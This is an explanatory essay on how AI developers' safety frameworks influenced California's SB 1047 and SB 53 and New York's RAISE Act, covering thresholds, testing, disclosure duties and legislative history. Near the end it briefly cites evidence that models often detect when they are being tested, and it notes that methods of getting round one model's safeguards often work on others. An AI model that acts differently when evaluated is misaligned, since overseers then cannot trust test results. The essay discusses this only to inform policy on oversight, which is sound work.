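# How company AI safety frameworks became the model for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

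## Company safety frameworks and the two state laws in outline

A company safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do if a test finds that ability. Anthropic voluntarily published the first one in September 2023, and most of the leading developers followed. Two US states have since made the practice a legal requirement. California did so through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Under both laws, the largest developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the statutory name for the document.

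The laws clearly resemble company practice. It is harder to show that lawmakers copied a given provision from a company, because developers, state legislators and European regulators were all drawing on the same small set of ideas during the same few years.

### Frontier models, training compute and capability tests

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Both states define the term more precisely, using training compute. A model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and both laws set the threshold at 10^26. One chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips running continuously at that speed would need a little under four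 months.

The count covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on later training has made a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

Compute measures effort rather than ability, and as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. But a developer can calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The California law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, the first by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can apply a definition early and whether outsiders can verify the result. Legislators also acknowledged in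 a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

A developer can tell from compute which models the law covers, but somebody has to test a model to learn what it can do. A capability test, or evaluation, measures whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing or help a person do it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices with a task. It also measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

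A test like this can easily underestimate what a model can do. If testers prompt the model carelessly, or test only a version that refuses dangerous requests, they learn little about what a determined user could get it to do. Some developers therefore commit to "full capability elicitation", a serious attempt to draw out the model's full abilities. METR found that commitment in seven of the twelve company frameworks it compared.

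Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a report that comes out with a new model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card.

### How a framework works, on one example

Eleven of those twelve frameworks cover help with biological weapons, so this risk is a good example to follow from start to finish. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts by listing "Biological and Chemical" as a tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For each category, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and an internal advisory group reviews and approves it.

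OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in this category if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

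OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Suppose 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with 2021 tools, 12% with last year's model and 18% with the new one. The new model adds 13 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 6 over last year's model. A developer that always compared a new model with the previous one could miss a large total increase because each individual increase was small.

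Companies then test their models against the risk thresholds in their frameworks. OpenAI has reported that its deep research agent, before the company added safeguards, was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

The results determine which safeguards a developer applies. Most frameworks include measures that stop users from misusing a released model, such as limits on access, and security that stops thieves from copying the weights. Theft matters because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. For a model at High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release.

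In the last step, OpenAI decides whether to deploy the model. It commits not to deploy a model that has reached the High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI judges what is sufficient, and it also wrote the threshold and ran the tests.

Other developers set different thresholds for the same danger, so a model could cross one developer's threshold but not another's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, called for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and also to deploy them. Google DeepMind's threshold was based on how much more harm actors with low to medium resources could be expected to cause than in a world without generative AI.

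### From one company to twelve

METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic's policy of that September was the first working example. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that same month at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in South Korea. The signatories promised to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. The commitments were voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

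In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six other signatories had published nothing by then, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment for governments, also counts at least twelve and adds that the number more than doubled during 2025. So only about five companies had a framework when California legislators took up SB 53 that January.

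The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them from 2026.

### The two laws side by side

California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that rewrites a law the governor has just signed. The table shows New York's law as amended.

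| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 |
| Effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
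| Main duties | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use; protect whistleblowers | Same duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement with the state |
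| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws define catastrophic risk in the same words, broadly as a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Developers are legally required to produce a transparency report when they release a model, and may include it in the model's system card.

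The revenue threshold divides developers into two tiers. For example, a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $50 million a year must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts at release, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports, but it does not need a framework. It would need one if a corporation with $10 billion in revenue controlled it, because both laws count the revenue of the whole group. The civil penalty in the last row of the table applies only to large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold, so a small developer that ignored its duties would face no fine under that clause.

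Neither legislature set its own capability threshold. Large developers must describe the thresholds they use, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can meet that requirement while keeping three different thresholds for biological weapons.

On November 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The article also reports that the new office at the Department of Financial Services had opened registration for large developers. Illinois has also enacted a law based on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

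### The Legislature's finding and the evidence for copying

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already voluntarily writing, using and publishing safety frameworks. Section 1(l) of the official print, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), calls this "an industry best practice". The legislators also found that not all developers were providing reporting "consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency and protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to become mandatory, standardized and objective.

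The complaint about consistency was well founded, since three of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds at all. The phrase "best practice" is more generous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and calculated that a company adopting the best current practices of all its peers would reach 54%, triple the implied median of 18%. Its assessors found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. By 2025 most leading developers published a framework as a matter of course, but the frameworks still lacked substance.

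Finding 1(l) shows that legislators knew of the company documents and treated them as established practice. But it does not name any company or give the origin of any of the ten matters that SB 53 requires a framework to address. Evidence that those were copied must therefore come from the individual provisions, and it is stronger for some than for others.

The strongest evidence that a law was modeled on a particular company's policy is a committee analysis, a finding or a sponsor's statement in the legislative record that identifies that policy as the model.

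Shared wording is weaker evidence, but it can still be convincing if the passage is long or unusual enough. In the clearest case, finding 8 of the New York amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repeats California's finding 1(l) almost word for word, with "information" in place of "reporting". The shared sentence is more than forty words long, too long for the match to be a coincidence. A short match proves much less. Meta's policy is titled *Frontier AI Framework*, which is also the statutory term, but the *International AI Safety Report* lists that phrase as one of several general names for such documents, so California's drafters could have taken it from many other sources.

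A shared function with no documented link is the weakest evidence of influence. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures to secure model weights, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Legislators may have taken that requirement from the companies, but they may equally have kept it from SB 1047, which would have required cybersecurity protections before training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The resemblance shows that the law and the practice serve the same purpose, but not how the provision got into the bill.

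A company framework written after SB 53 passed cannot have been a source for the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If SB 53 shares a phrase with a company framework from 2026, the company may well have taken it from the statute.

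## The safety and security protocol in SB 1047

California legislators first tried to make safety frameworks compulsory in 2024, with SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who later wrote SB 53, wrote the bill. The required document was called a "safety and security protocol". Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

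SB 1047 would have required developers to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, which several leading companies were already doing in some form. It would also have held developers to safety standards that the state set and a court could apply. Supporters tended to defend the protocol, while opponents mostly attacked the standards.

### Covered models and critical harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model also created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

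The cost condition made the bill narrower than SB 53. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million would have fallen outside SB 1047, but it counts as a frontier model under SB 53. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute thresholds each year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation unless legislators amended them. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times what any existing model had needed.

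The bill defined "critical harm" as any of the following, if a covered model caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
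- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Legislators excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so harm from a model repeating a chemistry textbook would not have counted. They gave no number for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries were enough.

### Writing, publishing and following the protocol

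A developer needed a protocol before it began the initial training of a covered model. There was no model to test yet, so the protocol had to set out a procedure for later testing whether the model, or copies and modified versions of it, would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to explain how the tests accounted for later changes, such as fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools or removing its safeguards, and to consider whether someone could use the model to make another dangerous one.

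The protocol also had to describe the developer's safeguards, the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down, and the procedure for changing the protocol. The developer had to state the protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to readily check whether it had followed them. Many companies would have struggled to meet that last requirement, since assessors in 2025 often found the commitments in their frameworks too vague to check.

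SB 1047 had a single legal test, whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and left the developer to work out how to measure that risk. The bill's list of requirements for the protocol did not include capability thresholds, which are central to most company frameworks.

The developer had to designate senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors complied with the protocol. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The officer also had to explain how they had verified compliance and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent critical harm even if everyone followed it.

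SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. They could have removed passages only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full version. Developers would also have had to review the protocol every year, publish any material change within 30 days, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was available plus five years.

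From January 1, 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year and written a report, which the developer would also have had to publish in redacted form. The audit would have covered the state's standards as well as the company's own promises. The Government Operations Agency would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so the first audits could have taken place before those rules existed.

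### The standards set by the state

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care comes from negligence law, where a court asks whether someone took the precautions a sensible person would have taken in their position. In judging a developer's care, a court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers with comparable models.

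The comparison with other developers would have given voluntary practice some legal force. Suppose one developer tested for biological risk only with multiple-choice questions, while its rivals ran trials with novices. A court could have counted the weaker testing against that developer, even though no statute required such trials. None of the four considerations was conclusive, so a developer could have matched its rivals and still lost in court.

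The bill would have banned releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Under the same condition, it would have banned internal use of the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. OpenAI makes a similar promise about models at its High threshold, but judges for itself whether it has kept that promise. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have challenged the developer's judgement in court.

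Before training a covered model, developers also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and modified version under the developer's control. It did not include copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. Before shutting a model down, the developer had to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

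The protocol had to specify protections that, if successfully implemented, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. Developers could choose their own methods, but publishing and following a weak protocol would not have met this requirement.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, such as failing to publish a protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance.

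### How the bill changed during 2024

Early versions of SB 1047 required developers to assess a model's safety before training it. In March, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), objected to this "positive safety determination." By June, the bill had made the determination optional. Developers could receive a "limited duty exemption" if they certified, under penalty of perjury, that a planned model would have no hazardous capability. The coalition replied that developers could not know this without training the model first.

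The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the exemption confusing and removed it, so every developer of a covered model would need a protocol. The committee's amendments dropped a ban on starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, and made the wording of the ban on release stricter. Developers would now have to consider official guidance rather than implement it. The amendments also made outside audits mandatory, originally starting in 2028.

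In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it further. The company wanted the state to require a protocol but not to prescribe or enforce its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that companies had published and implemented their protocols and were being honest about them. If a flaw in a company's protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic argued that safety methods were too new for officials to know which ones worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product launch.

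Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that passed.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Included, with three other factors |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator | Abolished, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
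| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Main penalty limited to actual harm or an imminent threat; court orders available for any violation |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the new regulator | Publication, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
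| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Removed |
| Remove identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing | Kept |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | 72 hours kept |

The June version of the bill required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text referred instead to "reasonable care", which shifts the focus from the likely result to the developer's conduct.

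Anthropic clearly influenced the bill, since it made its requests in writing and several of them appeared in the text within weeks. It asked legislators to make the quality of a developer's protocol count in court, but the bill already contained a test for that quality. The June version required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that addressed whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to others, and the final list of factors uses the same three words.

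On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. The company now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that courts could issue orders before any harm had occurred, and that auditors would have to judge a standard as open-ended as reasonable care.

### Promises the companies had already made

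Senator Scott Wiener's main defence of the bill was that the companies had already agreed to do what it required. In his office's statement on final passage, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he said it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". According to Payment Expert (2024), he made the same argument to OpenAI, describing the commitment as one to test large models for catastrophic safety risk. The Assembly committee likewise wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

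In its July letter, Anthropic called safety and security protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, a policy from the start-up Magic, and the documents that sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul summit. In August it said a law would still help because some companies had no such policy, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its policy or test results.

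Wiener's description understated the rest of the bill, which would have let a court judge a developer's care and impose a penalty based on its computing costs. Companies had not agreed to either by promising to test their models. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, said the safeguards and policies mostly amounted to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That is a fair summary of the protocol duty, but it leaves out the standards that could have made a developer liable. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and pointed out that it created no licensing regime.

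OpenAI opposed the bill but did not dispute the value of protocols. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate frontier models, because risks such as biological weapons are matters of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It cited its voluntary commitments to the White House as part of a federal effort already under way. Wiener also cited voluntary commitments, but to argue that his bill required little.

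Meta objected to the testing itself. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta accused legislators of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". It said there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill contemplated, and that the bill placed unrealistic obligations on developers of open-source models. Anthropic's list that summer of companies with a safety framework did not include Meta. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google also opposed the bill, and that Google, Meta and OpenAI shared a concern about innovation.

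Even after the August amendments, a coalition letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), focused on liability. The coalition said developers would be liable for harm from models that others built on theirs, which would discourage them from releasing large models openly. The Assembly committee had partly supported this concern in June. It noted that a developer might train a model on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), while fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could begin to change the model's behaviour. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety given how much others could retrain it.

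### The governor's reasons for the veto

Newsom's most specific objection concerned which models the bill covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. Taken at face value, this objection supports requiring a protocol from more developers.

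He also complained that the bill ignored whether people deploy a model in high-risk settings, rely on it for critical decisions or give it sensitive data. In his view, the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. The criticism partly applies to the protocol, since a developer would have needed one even if its customers only used the model to summarise emails. It is less convincing against the ban on release, which depended on an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

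Newsom also argued that regulation of such a young technology must be adaptable, and that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The protocol was one of the most adaptable parts of the bill. Whereas a standard fixed in law could become outdated, each developer would write its own protocol, review it annually and change it as methods improved. Legislators had also provided for annual updates to the compute thresholds. Senator Scott Wiener called the suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

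In his veto message, Newsom also warned against curtailing innovation in a state he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Writing a protocol would impose some burden, but Anthropic, which already had a similar policy, thought companies like itself could manage the burden of the bill. Newsom also pointed to ongoing work, including federal guidance on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure. That work was a reason to wait for more evidence, but it was a stronger reason to delay setting state standards than to delay requiring companies to describe their own methods.

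Newsom did not accept OpenAI's argument for leaving regulation to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, but that it had to be based on evidence and science.

Newsom did not object to the protocol itself, and he wrote in his message, "Safety protocols must be adopted." He may have meant protocols in general, not the document Wiener had specified. But he also wanted clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors," so he was not asking for purely voluntary action. He did not mention the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement or the audits, although industry had spent much of the year attacking the liability and shutdown provisions.

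Newsom's objection to compute thresholds did not last. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. After the veto, he had convened a working group to provide the evidence he found missing, and Wiener narrowed SB 53, his next bill, to follow the group's recommendations.

In August 2024, Anthropic warned that if a law only required companies to publish their plans, they could "declare very weak safety and security practices" with little to fear except public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes.

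## The 2025 working group report and its case for disclosure

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to help the state find another approach. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor Newsom's office, 2024) said they would help develop "workable guardrails" from an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. In his veto message, Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for lacking almost exactly this kind of analysis.

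Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024) and had written that it would harm American innovation. But Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both urged state leaders to support the bill, reviewed the group's draft report.

The group published that draft on March 18, 2025, took public comments for three weeks and released the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles for state policy. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers, and all the contributors wrote in a personal capacity. The group concentrated on frontier models, as Newsom had asked, and left out subjects such as jobs and the environmental impact of data centres.

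### The argument for compulsory disclosure

The group first explained why the state should act before a frontier model had caused a catastrophe. It argued that evidence can include more than observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It also described the Morris worm, a self-copying program that compromised 5% to 10% of internet-connected machines within a day in 1988. Researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses long before, but many remained after the attack because engineers had already settled the internet's basic design.

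Acting early is also risky, because a rule based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favoured rules that would produce more evidence, especially rules requiring developers to disclose what they know.

Developers know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks. Officials need that knowledge to buy AI systems sensibly, write good rules and decide where to use limited enforcement resources. Companies that build products on a model need the same knowledge to choose their safeguards. The group wanted most disclosures to be public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens often notice harm before governments do.

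The group then sought to show that developers were not sharing enough voluntarily. It relied mainly on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Bommasani and other researchers scored 14 major developers on what they made public. On average, developers scored 47% for information about risks, 31% for how they reduced those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use. These are percentages of a checklist that the researchers chose, so they don't measure how much of the important information is public.

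The average overall score on the index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, while most disclosure was still voluntary, so low scores alone do not show that a law is necessary. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, cited these figures in its comments on the draft but still supported regulation. It argued that companies test for the same danger in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, and that a company can drop a voluntary commitment when its business incentives change. It pointed to press reports that Google was releasing Gemini models faster than the safety reports on them. CDT's argument for a legal duty is stronger than the one based on low scores, because it would still hold if the average kept rising.

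The group also argued that disclosure would put little burden on developers. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They can describe risks in general terms, withhold details of a specific vulnerability until someone has had a chance to fix it, and give commercially sensitive material to the government in confidence. The group thought the industry had not reached the "Pareto frontier", where improving one thing, such as openness, must make another worse, such as security. The argument is convincing for a developer that only needs to post an existing safety framework online, but a developer without one would have to write it and run the tests.

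Developers could still disclose things that aren't true, so the group proposed an approach it called "trust but verify", in which the state relies on developers' expertise but makes sure that independent people can check their claims. The group's argument therefore supports both a duty to disclose and a duty to allow checking, and a legislature that adopted only the first would be following only half of the argument.

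### What the tobacco and oil cases support

The group used tobacco and energy to show what can happen when companies keep their knowledge of a risk private. By the 1950s, outside researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they emphasised uncertainty and supported research organisations that would call for more studies. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this mild wording and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on every packet. In 1998 they settled with state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

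The energy case is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use, six months after a Stanford engineer told its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

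In both industries, companies hid or contradicted research results. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that found its model could help novices make a biological weapon and kept quiet about it. A duty to publish test results, as companies do in system cards, addresses that problem directly.

The cases give much less support to a duty to publish a framework. Suppose a cigarette company had published one in 1954, promising to study lung cancer and to act if its research confirmed a link. The company could have pointed to that promise for years while it kept the research secret and called for more studies. A framework is useful because it fixes a company's promises in advance. If a developer has promised to run trials with novices before each release, outsiders can notice when a system card contains no such trial. That is a good reason to require both frameworks and system cards,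 but the group's history doesn't support it, because the group did not describe any published safety promise that a tobacco or oil company had broken.

People outside the tobacco and oil companies also knew the central facts. Doctors had published evidence against smoking by the 1950s, and ExxonMobil's projections matched those of independent academics. Disclosure would mainly have made the companies' denials harder to sustain. Outsiders usually cannot test an unreleased AI model or inspect its developer's internal safeguards, so the developer's private knowledge matters more, and on this point the case for disclosure is stronger for AI than it was for cigarettes.

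The group also cited more positive examples, seat belts, pesticide regulation and building codes, to show that regulation and innovation can coexist. But all three rely on standards that the state sets for the product or its use. For instance, California's building rules limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and builders must meet that limit, not just publish a policy of their own. The group did not propose a comparable standard for AI models. It described current methods of testing models as "nascent and ad hoc", which makes such a standard hard to write. Anthropic had objected to state-set standards on similar grounds during the debate over SB 1047.

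### Company frameworks and system cards

Bommasani and colleagues wanted more transparency on how developers acquire training data, manage risks, protect model weights, test models before release and track how people use them. Company frameworks already covered parts of risk management, weight security and pre-release testing, and system cards reported test results. On risk management, the group wanted developers to explain how each safeguard relates to a risk and to share their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

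The group was cautious about the frameworks companies had already published. It noted that many had thresholds for triggering specific safety measures, but wrote that "only time" would show whether real accountability followed. Where competition discouraged companies from taking part, the group wanted policy incentives for developers to "create and follow through on stated safety practices", including those in existing frameworks. This passage comes closest in the report to the duty that California later enacted, though in it the group does not say that the state should require every large developer to write a framework.

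A developer with no safety policy could satisfy a pure disclosure rule by admitting that it had none. Anthropic raised this problem in its response to the March draft, noting that no law required frontier developers to have a safety and security policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or to publish the policy or its test results, and that as a result not all of them did. Anthropic also said that many of the group's recommendations reflected "industry best practices" that it already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. The Legislature's finding in SB 53 later used almost the same phrase, but the phrase is too common to show that legislators took it from Anthropic.

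System cards supplied much of the group's most recent evidence about risk. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stronger safeguards it reserves for models that could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Such disclosures can be very useful to policymakers, but all of these were voluntary, so the group depended heavily on what companies chose to publish.

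The results may also be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues cited new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a test could underestimate the harm a model would do in ordinary use. CDT raised a simpler problem, noting that when the research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, its results differed substantially from OpenAI's own. CDT wanted developers to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat their tests, because a rating such as "low" or "medium" alone gives outsiders very little to check.

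### Outside testers, whistleblowers and incident reports

The group's main proposal for verification was to let more outsiders test models. Thousands of people are willing to look for flaws, far more than any developer employs. They come from more varied backgrounds and have no contract with the company that might influence their findings. But many developers' terms of service prohibit this research, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", legal protection for people who test models in good faith. The group supported the idea and also wanted a system for companies to warn each other, since a method of getting round one model's safeguards often works on others.

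This kind of research mostly examines models that are already public, whereas in a third-party audit an outsider checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Bommasani and colleagues spoke favourably of "third-party auditing" in several places, but did not say who should audit a developer, how often, or against what standard. CDT noted that the draft also did not discuss how to encourage developers to let qualified outsiders assess a model's risks before release. The final version suggested that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to carry out standardised risk evaluations, but did not say that developers must undergo them.

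Employees can reveal things that outside testers never see. The group observed that whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct. An employee who reported that a company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy might therefore have no protection, because the breach might not be illegal. The group suggested that legislators consider covering a wider range of good-faith reports, and asked whether protection should extend to contractors.

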